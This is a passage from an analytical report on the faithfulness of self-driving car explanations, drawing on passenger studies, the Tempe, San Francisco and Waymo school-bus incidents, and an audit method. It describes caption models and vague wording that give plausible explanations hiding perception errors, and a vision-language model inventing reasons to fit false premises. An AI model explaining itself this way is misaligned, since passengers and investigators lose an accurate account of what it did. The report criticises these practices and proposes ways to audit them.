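| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Every difference between the versions was statistically significant (p < .001). Kaufman and colleagues do not report standardised effect sizes, but their standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of about 2.5 points. On that estimate, the effects of a wrong reason were large for a change of a few words. It lowered satisfaction by about 1.25 standard deviations and confidence in the driving by a little over 0.5.

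The fall in confidence surprised the researchers because the car drove exactly the same way each time, but it may have been reasonable. A passenger might see the word "cyclist" on the screen while a pedestrian crosses. If the message repeats the class in the perception record, the software has misclassified the pedestrian, and the passenger has good reason to worry about what the car will do next. But if a separate caption model wrote the message, the driving software may have classified the pedestrian correctly. The participants couldn't tell which kind of message they were hearing.

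Confidence fell by about 1.5 points when the reason was wrong and by another 0.8 when the action was wrong as well. This does not prove that wrong reasons lower confidence more than wrong actions, because the experiment had no version with a wrong action and a correct reason, and ratings had less room to fall by the time the wrong action was added.

Some of the wrong actions would have caused a crash if the car had performed them, while others would only have led to a wrong turn. The more dangerous ones lowered confidence in the driving by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by a further 0.46.

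People were less willing to rely on the car in situations they considered harmful, but more willing in ones they considered difficult, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult situations and less in harmful ones. This last result is hard to interpret because people usually rated difficult situations as harmful too (r = 0.69).

When asked afterwards what had influenced their choices, participants rated the accuracy of the explanation above the car's driving ability. The experiment's design probably encouraged this, since the explanation changed from clip to clip and the driving did not. Participants also watched the same scene three times with three different explanations, which would make an error stand out. Because every clip had an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

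### Vague explanations that hide errors

A developer could avoid some of these penalties by making the messages less specific. A specific explanation names the object and its role, as in "cyclist ahead in our lane". An abstract one, such as "road user ahead", can stay true even when the software has misclassified the cyclist. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested whether abstract explanations would make passengers feel safer in a car with imperfect perception.

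Their 39 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and took three simulated rides of about four or five minutes through the same town. A voice announced nearby objects and gave reasons for the car's actions. The researchers drafted the messages with a tree-based explainer like the one in Omeiza's thesis, and used hand-written rules whenever their explainer predicted the wrong action. They then edited the drafts, adding errors based on mistakes real classifiers make. These errors did not affect the driving.

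The rides differed in what the voice gave away:

- On the abstract ride, pedestrians were "road users", everything else that moved was a "vehicle", and traffic lights were "traffic signs" of no stated colour.
- On the specific ride with 5% errors, one explanation in 22 was wrong. It called a car a van.
- On the specific ride with 50% errors, 12 explanations in 24 were wrong. One called a pedestrian a cyclist, and another described a green light as switched off.

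It is unclear how many errors the abstract messages concealed, because the paper describes the error rate on that ride as undefined in one place and lists it as zero in another.

After each ride, participants rated their sense of safety, their anxiety and their wish to take over on scales from 1 to 7. They could not take control, but during the ride they could press a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

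| Average | Abstract | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Omeiza and colleagues predicted that people would feel safer with the abstract messages, but the results did not support this prediction. People felt almost equally safe on the abstract ride and the specific ride with few errors. The paper's opening summary links abstract explanations to lower feelings of safety, but the difference was 0.04 points and was not statistically significant.

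When specific messages exposed many errors, passengers' anxiety was 1.14 points higher and their sense of safety 1.07 points lower than on the ride with specific messages and few errors. Each difference was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Their wish to take over was not reliably higher, even though they pressed the button three times as often.

Passengers were less anxious (p = .003), pressed a button less often (p = .002) and had a weaker wish to take over (p = .017) when abstract messages hid errors than when specific messages exposed many of them. Their ratings of felt safety were also about a point higher, though with 39 people this difference was not significant. Abstract messages did not make people feel safer than specific messages that were nearly always right.

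After the ride with 50% errors, 25 of the 39 participants described the explanations as implausible, compared with three after the ride with 5%. One participant had wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check the car's decisions, in effect doing a safety driver's job without the controls to intervene. Another noticed the errors but still felt safe, and some people gave the car credit for detecting an obstacle and responding properly even when it named the wrong kind.

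Six people found the abstract messages unintelligible, five called them vague, and one wanted to hear whether the traffic light was red or green. But another participant said that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to have "a better understanding of the surroundings", because the explanation was correct.

Abstract wording can also hide a misclassified cyclist. When a message repeats the class in the perception record, a passenger can notice the error because the message doesn't match what they see. On the abstract ride, messages normally called a bicycle a "vehicle", so the wording would have been the same whether the recorded class was right or wrong.

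The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, partly to test whether anxiety was related to where people looked. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between anxiety and how far a person's gaze deviated from a reference pattern. This was a weak test because the reference pattern came from a single researcher who already knew the rides, but the result doesn't support the idea that a car could detect a worried passenger from gaze alone.

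### What a rating can detect

Participants in these experiments gave lower ratings to explanations that conflicted with what they could see, but they had no way to tell whether an explanation matched what the software was doing. If the car in Kaufman's pedestrian clip had braked for an unrelated reason (Case B), or had tracked the pedestrian as a vehicle while a caption model supplied the right word (Case C), participants would have given the correct message the same ratings.

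Ratings can even favour the less informative explanation. On the ride with 50% errors, the wrong messages accurately reported the classes that the simulated perception system had supposedly assigned, yet passengers were most anxious on that ride. A company that adjusted its messages to raise passenger ratings would have an incentive to remove the class names, or to let a caption model correct them. Either change would stop passengers from noticing the perception system's errors.

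Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness on logical grounds, and these results show how it would fail in practice. High ratings show only that passengers noticed no error. Low ratings can still help engineers find faults, because when many passengers object to a message, either the software has misread something or the message generator has a fault.

People are good at spotting errors in an explanation when they have the evidence to check it. Atakishiyev and colleagues gave a vision-language model five road scenes and asked it questions with false premises, such as why the car was turning right when it was going straight. The model's answers gave made-up reasons based on those premises. The researchers had told the 20 participants what the car was doing, so the wrong answers contradicted a fact they knew. All 20 rejected the answers in three scenes, and in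 the other two a few were unsure but nobody accepted them.

The same participants were less certain about the model's answers to ordinary questions. In two of the five scenes, only 12 of the 20 judged the answer correct. Seventeen said that incorrect answers would affect how safe they felt, but this was a prediction, not a measurement of their feelings.

There is much less evidence on errors that people cannot easily check. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss wrong AI explanations and believe the system anyway. Kaufman's team expects passengers to do better in cars because most people understand driving. That knowledge helps when a message describes a pedestrian as a cyclist, but not in Case C.

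Passengers in a real robotaxi could be more or less sensitive to errors than these participants, who had little to do except watch, listen and judge. A rider reading on a phone may look up after the pedestrian has gone, and will probably miss errors that a participant would catch. But a real passenger could be hurt in a crash, unlike someone watching a video, so the errors they do notice may be more frightening.

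The error rates were also unusually high. Two-thirds of the messages in Kaufman's experiment were wrong, as were half of those on Omeiza's worst ride. Passengers in a commercial service are more likely to encounter an occasional error, and there is little evidence about how they would respond. The specific ride with one wrong message in 22 went about as well as the abstract ride, but there was no error-free specific ride to compare it with. If one small mistake barely affects how passengers feel, their ratings could fail to reflect even some errors they can see.

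Another limit is that the errors had no consequences. In Omeiza's simulator, the car drove safely whatever the voice called the road users around it. In a real car, misclassifying a cyclist can lead to a wrong forecast and then to a bad manoeuvre. None of these studies tested what happens when passengers hear a correct message about a cyclist just before the car passes too close. An experiment could measure whether the message makes them slower to notice the danger or to press "Pull over".

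### Whether trust followed reliability

A passenger's trust is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the car's reliability. The ride with 50% errors comes closest to showing this. As the simulated perception system became less accurate, with errors in the specific messages rising from 5% to 50%, participants felt less safe, and the number whose comments expressed distrust rose from none to six.

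That result is limited because Omeiza and colleagues measured felt safety on a scale but did not measure trust in the same way, and because the car avoided collisions on every ride. Passengers could respond to the perception errors only because the messages revealed them. Abstract messages would have been the same whether the car made one perception error or a dozen, so passengers would have had no basis for adjusting their trust.

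In Kaufman's experiment, confidence in the driving was 2.3 points lower with entirely wrong messages than with correct ones, even though the quality of the driving was the same. Confidence followed the reliability of the explanations. In a real car, it might also follow the reliability of the car itself if the messages came from the perception record, but much less so if a separate model wrote them.

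The effect did not extend to participants' overall trust in autonomous vehicles, which did not change between the questions they answered before the clips and the same questions afterward, even though most of the messages had been wrong. The only change was that they became less likely to say they understood why such vehicles make their decisions. People who began with more trust tended to feel more comfortable relying on the car (r = 0.52) and more confident in its driving (r = 0.51).

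In other studies, trust changed even though the car became no more reliable. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, trust rose when the same kind of explanation came seven seconds before an action instead of just after it. Jin and colleagues found that trust varied with the style of the message. Developers can change timing and style without improving the perception system, so an increase in trust from either doesn't show that passengers are judging the car more accurately.

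A direct test would vary how well the car perceives and drives while keeping its messages equally convincing. Passengers could then judge only by the car's behaviour, and a difference could take many trips to appear. The longest of these driving experiments gave each person about half an hour in a simulated car. Someone who takes a robotaxi to work every day would have far more chances to learn how reliable its messages are, but might also stop reading them.

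## Road cases in which the vehicle misread a pedestrian, cyclist or signal

In the simulator studies, researchers chose the errors and made sure the car drove safely anyway. On public roads, cars have misread a pedestrian, a collision and the situation around a school bus, and driven dangerously as a result. Investigators of these incidents had access to logs and recordings that passengers never see.

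The official records of the four incidents below contain no account of a passenger receiving a wrong explanation. No passenger was aboard in two of the incidents, and the records of the other two contain no mention of one. The cases show what each vehicle registered and what people said about it afterwards, but they can only suggest how a plausible message might have hidden the error.

### Tempe, March 2018

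On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit had fitted with its own experimental software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

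The road had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with only a safety driver inside. A dashboard tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, so nobody received an explanation of what the software had detected.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classed her as a pedestrian.

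| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
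| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the object's class. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

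At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had just classified the woman as a "vehicle". It had no history for her in that class, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had a history for her as a vehicle, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. For the next second or so, the prediction switched back and forth as her classification changed. When the software classified her as a "bicycle", it again predicted at first that she would stay still, then a tenth of a second later that she would move along the left lane.

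The pedestrian was walking across the lanes towards the car's path. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which could have shown this. Even when it kept a classification long enough to build up some history, it predicted her path by combining that history with the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist.

Classifying her as a pedestrian would probably have helped. The software also gave pedestrians no set goal away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measuring their motion. The NTSB says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own description of how the software could predict a mid-block crossing.

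By 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software had gone back to classifying her as "other" and treated her as stationary, so it planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds it classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, and there was no longer room to steer around her.

Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking. The car travelled almost 19 metres during that second without alerting the safety driver. By then, braking within the software's limits could not prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown.

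The car had already begun to slow slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Its forward camera showed the woman from about two seconds before impact. A caption model given those images and the falling speed could easily have written "Slowing for a pedestrian". That caption would have described the scene correctly but been wrong about how the car had classified her and why it was slowing.

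A message built from the perception record might not have exposed the error either. At 2.5 seconds it could have read "Cyclist in the left lane", which many people would accept as a description of a woman with a bicycle. The software's more serious mistake was in predicting which direction she would move. A display of predicted paths would have shown this, and a drawing that kept switching between a vehicle and a bicycle could have warned an attentive safety driver that something was wrong.

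The safety driver's account conflicted with the records. She told investigators that she had been interacting with the tablet moments before the crash, but its log showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, and a camera facing her showed her looking down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. Her explanation was plausible because checking a screen is part of a safety driver's job, and the investigators needed three separate records to test it.

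The misclassification was only part of the reason the woman died. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of safety drivers among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object is reclassified, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a crash is unavoidable.

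### San Francisco, October 2023

A driverless robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned, made a different kind of mistake on 2 October 2023, when a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Cruise reported that its car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided, in a blog post about an analysis it commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent.

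The Cruise car then hit her too. Accounts of its braking differ. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, that the car "braked aggressively". Carrier Management (2024), citing Exponent's findings, reported that the car slowed marginally, a fraction of a second before impact. Both could be true if the car braked hard but too late to lose much speed.

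The car failed to locate the woman once she was on the ground, where the lidar could detect little of her except her legs. The car's left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

After a collision, the car's software classifies the impact, which determines whether the car stays where it is or pulls over out of traffic. The software classed this frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. It moved about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph (12.4 km/h), dragging the woman underneath. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

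Cruise's recall report does not mention a passenger or any message inside the car. A message such as "Pulling over after a collision" would have been faithful, because the software had registered a collision and was pulling over in response. The incident resembles Case D, the phantom cyclist, except that nobody in the Cruise car could have spotted the error by looking out of the window.

A more specific message, "Side collision detected", would have been easier to doubt for someone who had just seen the woman land in front of the car. But at 7.7 mph a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, so a passenger would have had almost no time to react.

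Cruise had much longer to correct its own account of the crash. When it issued a press statement and showed journalists an early video that night, its employees did not yet know that the car, after hitting the woman and stopping, had pulled forward with her underneath. By the next morning more than 100 of them knew, including some who would brief officials that day, but Cruise still did not correct the statement. In early messages to some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to documents that Bloomberg News reviewed and Fortune (2024) described.

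Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators and the media. The firm found that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging by playing officials a 45-second video and letting it "speak for itself". In three meetings, connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. However, according to Luu, who published a summary of the law firm's report, the California DMV claimed that the video did not show the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

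Quinn Emanuel blamed the omission partly on Cruise's leaders, who were fixated on correcting media reports that their car had caused the accident. The Nissan had hit the woman first, as they said, but that did not explain why Cruise's car started moving again after it had stopped following a collision, which was what a regulator most needed to know about the company's software.

The law firm concluded that the evidence it had seen did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Cruise later admitted to more than the firm had found. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record. According to Claims Journal (2024), the Justice Department said Cruise had left out key details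 of the crash, and prosecutors deferred the case under a three-year agreement.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 copies of its driverless software. The company said the updated software would have kept the car where it was. It estimated that a similar error with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so even extensive road testing might never have revealed it.

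### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

School buses in the United States use flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus, to stop traffic while children get on or off. Drivers must stay stopped as long as the signals are active. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past buses while the signals were still active. The known causes include a software error and a wrong answer from a person.

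The first federal investigation followed a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car approached a stopped bus from a side street on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. There was no safety driver, and NHTSA does not mention a passenger.

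In its first explanation, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign "were not visible". A spokesperson added that the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, TechInformed reported.

Two months later, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gave a different cause for a wider set of incidents. The company's cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, some cars that were yielding to a school bus incorrectly classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

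In these incidents, the cars responded correctly to the bus at first, then moved off. A status message reading "Yielding to school bus" would initially have been accurate. "Moving to let the bus through" might then have faithfully described the car's next action, and would have sounded considerate. A passenger would have needed to notice the stop arm and know the rule to recognise the mistake.

Both explanations may be correct, because they may concern different incidents. In its recall report, Waymo dates the first known case of the defect to 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, but does not name the city. Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, while NHTSA describes one that stopped. If these were the same incident, Waymo's original explanation was at best incomplete. If the signals really were out of view in Atlanta, the car must have stopped for some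 other reason, which Waymo did not give in its statement.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported 12 citations and no collisions related to the defect. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district complained of 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, but Waymo should not have told the district that updates were in place before it had finished installing them.

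On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus, and this time the records pointed to a person's mistake. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. While three other vehicles drove past, the car sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

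An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. It was one of six vehicles that passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The software was unsure about the signals and sent a question to the assistant, who gave the wrong answer, though a bystander would reasonably have assumed that the car had failed to recognise the signals. An explanation such as "Proceeding because the bus signals are off" would have given the answer the car acted on but left out the software's uncertainty and the assistant's part in the decision. A useful record has to show who supplied each piece of information.

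The school-bus investigations remain open. NHTSA has begun a recall query to examine whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, some of which could involve remote assistants. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

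School Bus Fleet reported that human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations. The totals alone cannot show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than human drivers, because people drive far more vehicles there. Waymo's cars kept passing buses after the company identified a cause and fixed it, which matters more for judging explanations.

### Police hand signals

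In a similar case, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because they might not stay stopped after obeying a hand signal from a police officer directing traffic, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had fixed this fault before it filed the recall, but it was still working on a remedy for a separate fault that let cars enter closed freeway lanes.

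A passenger would have little reason to worry when the car first stopped for the officer. The message "Stopping for police officer" would be correct, and the passenger could confirm it through the window. But it would not show whether the software recognized that it had to wait until the officer waved it on.

### Which records exposed the errors

In each of the four incidents, the car detected or reacted to something relevant, but its software or a remote assistant misinterpreted it. A message such as "Pedestrian detected" or "Stopping for school bus" could have been true without warning passengers what the car would do next. In San Francisco, Atlanta and Austin, the car moved dangerously after it had stopped, when a passenger might have felt safest.

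Video could show that the driving was wrong, but investigators needed other records to find out why.

| Incident | What video showed | What was needed to find the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The car hit a woman crossing the road | Times of each detection, class, predicted path and braking decision |
| San Francisco | The car stopped, then dragged a woman | The class the software gave the collision, and the lane it thought the car was in |
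| Atlanta | The car drove around a stopped school bus | What the car detected when it stopped, and why it moved again |
| Austin | The car stopped, then passed a school bus | The question to remote assistance and the reply |

A log with only the final class of each object would not have been enough to identify these faults. In Tempe, the software last classified the woman as "bicycle", which seems a small error for someone pushing one. Only the full sequence of classes showed that the software had repeatedly discarded her tracking history. In Motional's cyclist test, the car assigned the right class but the planner did not act on it, so even a complete list of classes would not have revealed the fault.

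These cases came to light because somebody was hurt or a camera recorded an obvious violation. When a car misreads a cyclist but still passes safely, there may be no complaint or investigation. The cases therefore can't show how often vehicles misread the road, and they probably leave out most of the errors that would be easiest to hide with a plausible explanation.

Investigators also depend heavily on the companies whose vehicles they are investigating. Uber gave the NTSB its logs and a playback of the sensor data. The Volvo's factory-fitted recorders provided an independent check on the car's motion, but they did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so the investigators had to rely on Uber's data for that.

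## Comparing an explanation with the vehicle's perception record

In the road cases, investigators started with a crash or a violation and worked back through the logs. An auditor can use similar data from ordinary rides to compare many explanations with what the software logged and what was on the road. This can reveal Case C, in which the message correctly names a cyclist but the driving software is tracking a vehicle.

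### How the audit works

The auditor should first choose which events to check, including some in which the car gave no explanation. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian gives no message about them, so a sample of messages alone would leave out some of the worst errors. The sample could include times when the car braked, stopped or changed lane, and times when someone walked or cycled near its path, whether or not the car reacted. The auditor should also report how often the car gave no explanation or only an abstract one. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by withholding specific messages whenever the software's confidence was low.

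Next, the auditor splits each explanation into claims. "Slowing for a cyclist ahead in our lane" contains four: the car is slowing, there is a cyclist, the cyclist is ahead in the car's lane, and the cyclist is the reason for slowing. The auditor can confirm the slowing with speed data, and can check the cyclist and their position against the perception record and the camera images. Neither the record nor the images can confirm that the car slowed because of the cyclist.

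Language models can name the same object in many ways, so the auditor needs a fixed list of objects and a rule for matching words to it. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test image descriptions in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*. They prompted three models to list the objects in 1,000 daytime images from a car's front camera in Boston. The list allowed seven types of object, including bicycles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and the researchers used a set of synonyms to help match the answers to human labels. They distinguish objects that a model reports but that are not in the image from objects that it misses.

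An audit of driving explanations would need some different rules from those used by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues, who told the models and the human annotators to ignore people on the pavement. That rule would exclude a pedestrian about to step into the road. Someone should also check the synonyms by hand, because "bike" can mean a bicycle or a motorcycle.

The auditor then has to align the timestamps. The screen, the perception software and the cameras may use different clocks. At 50 km/h a car travels about 7 metres in half a second, so a small offset can pair a message with the wrong object. A message may also appear before or after the decision it describes, so the auditor should check what the software had logged when the planner made the decision, rather than when the message appeared.

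The auditor should find the object in the perception record by its position, then compare its class. Searching for any logged cyclist could turn up one across the road, even though the record lists the cyclist in front of the car as a vehicle.

The auditor also notes the software's confidence. If the record gives an object a 55% chance of being a cyclist and a 40% chance of being a pedestrian, the message "cyclist" matches the logged class but omits considerable uncertainty. These percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects logged as cyclists with 90% confidence really are cyclists.

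People who have seen neither the message nor the logged class then label what was actually in the scene, using the raw camera images and lidar points. They can replay the scene and watch what an object does next, which the car could not do at the time. A dataset's existing labels may not be accurate enough for this. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues relabelled their images by hand because earlier research had found errors in the dataset's annotations.

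At least two people should label part of the sample separately. Cohen's kappa measures how well they agree, after correcting for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels they agree on and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance. The correction matters when most objects are vehicles. Two people who randomly labeled 95% of objects vehicles and 5% cyclists would agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa would be close to zero.

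Mahawatta Dona and colleagues report a kappa of 1, meaning perfect agreement between annotators. However, each annotator labelled half of the images and then checked the other's labels. An annotator may accept a label that they would not have chosen, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two sets of labels made separately.

Even careful labels can miss objects if they come only from the car's own sensors. If a van hides a cyclist from every sensor, for example, the annotators will miss the cyclist too. Annotators also need a "cannot tell" option for objects that are too distant or blurred to identify.

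Finally, the auditor scores each claim about an object twice, once against the perception record and once against the labelled scene.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 explanations that each name an object.

| | Matches the record | Does not match the record |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the scene | 910 | 20 |
| Does not match the scene | 50 | 20 |

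Of the 1,000 explanations, 930 name what was really there, so scene accuracy is 93%, and 960 name what the software logged, so record accuracy is 96%. A passenger with a clear view could object to the 70 explanations that don't match the scene, but would accept the other 930. In 20 of those 930, the software had classed the object as something else, and the passenger would not notice the error because the explanation names the object correctly.

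Readers cannot calculate the number of hidden misperceptions from the two percentages alone. With 93% and 96%, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 40, depending on how much the two kinds of mismatch overlap, so an auditor should publish all four counts.

In the 50 explanations that match only the record, the message repeated a perception error, so a passenger had a chance to notice it. The 20 that match neither are harder to interpret because the software may have classed a pedestrian correctly while the message generator wrote "cyclist", or both may have been wrong in different ways. In total, the software misperceived between 70 and 90 of the objects.

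Now suppose the company adds a caption model that uses the camera images to correct the 50 messages that matched only the record. Scene accuracy rises to 98%, and passengers have less reason to complain. But the car perceives the road no better than before, record accuracy falls to 91%, and the number of hidden misperceptions rises from 20 to 70.

### Separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and signals

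An overall score mostly reflects the objects that the explanations name most often, usually other vehicles. The table below divides the same 1,000 explanations by the object they name, again with invented numbers.

| Object named | Total | Match both | Only the record | Only the scene | Neither | Hidden misperceptions among messages that look right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 700 | 665 | 22 | 4 | 9 | 4 of 669 (0.6%) |
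| Pedestrian | 150 | 130 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 5 of 135 (3.7%) |
| Cyclist | 50 | 31 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 8 of 39 (20.5%) |
| Signal | 100 | 84 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 of 87 (3.4%) |

Across the whole sample, the software misperceived something in about 2% of the cases where the message looks right. For cyclists, the figure is about 20%. A company could truthfully report 96% record accuracy even if its software misclassified many of the cyclists its messages correctly named.

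The auditor should also group the results by what was actually on the road. If the software misclassifies a cyclist as a vehicle and the message repeats that class, "Slowing for a vehicle" counts as a vehicle explanation in the table above, and the error doesn't appear in the cyclist row.

Signals need additional checks because their state matters as well as their type. A message can correctly name a traffic light but give the wrong colour, and a car can recognise a school bus without detecting that its red lights are flashing.

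### How many events to check

The cyclist result in the example is alarming but imprecise, because 8 hidden misperceptions in 39 messages give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 36%.

Finding no errors at all also leaves some uncertainty. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on the error rate:

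$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the auditor finds no errors in 300 trials, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Estimating the error rate for cyclist events requires 300 of those events. Cyclists account for only 5% of the explanations in the example, so a random sample would need about 6,000 explanations to include that many cyclist events. It is more efficient to sample extra cyclist events, then give each one less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

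The trials also have to be independent. Ten messages about the same cyclist during one slow overtake are closer to one trial than to ten. Statisticians can estimate the effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of explanations from each ride and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a ride are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 300 explanations come from 30 rides and $\rho$ is 0.3, they are worth only about 81 independent trials. Finding no errors would then leave an upper bound of nearly 4%.

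These bounds apply only to the software and conditions in the sample. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software update, so a clean audit of the previous version would not have ruled it out. An audit of a few thousand explanations would also almost certainly miss an error as rare as the one in San Francisco, which Cruise estimated could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles.

### When the logged class keeps changing

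Perception software reclassifies objects as it receives new data, so a record may contain several answers to the question of what the software detected. Suppose the software classes a cyclist as follows, in another invented example:

| Time relative to the start of braking | Logged class |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 0.9 seconds before | Vehicle |
| 0.9 to 0.4 seconds before | Cyclist |
| 0.4 seconds before to 0.2 seconds after | Vehicle |
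| From 0.2 seconds after | Cyclist |

The screen shows "Slowing for a cyclist" 0.3 seconds after braking starts. This explanation matches the object class logged when the message appeared, but not the one logged when the car began to brake. It would also pass if the auditor accepted any class logged in the previous 1.5 seconds, but would fail if the auditor used the class that lasted longest before braking.

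The auditor should choose among these rules before seeing the results, because choosing afterward could make the explanations look better or worse. The class at the time of the planner's decision is the best choice for the main score, because the explanation is about that decision.

The auditor should score the number of changes separately, because instability can itself be dangerous, as it was in Tempe. The software may also lose an object and start tracking it again under a new identification number. The auditor then has to match the two entries by position and motion.

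### Why a match does not prove the cause

A match shows that the software detected the object, not that the object caused the car's action. "Stopping for a cyclist" in Motional's test would have counted among the 910 explanations that match both, although the planner was not acting on the cyclist.

The times in the record can sometimes disprove a stated cause. If the car started braking at 10.0 seconds and the software first detected the cyclist at 10.4 seconds, the cyclist was not the reason, unless a separate safety system had detected the cyclist earlier. A detection before braking proves much less, because a car on a busy street has nearly always detected several objects before it brakes, and a plausible message could name any of them.

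Some planners may also log which object limited the car's speed. An explanation that matches this entry is better supported than one that matches only the class of a detected object, but the auditor still has to use a counterfactual test to check that the entry is accurate.

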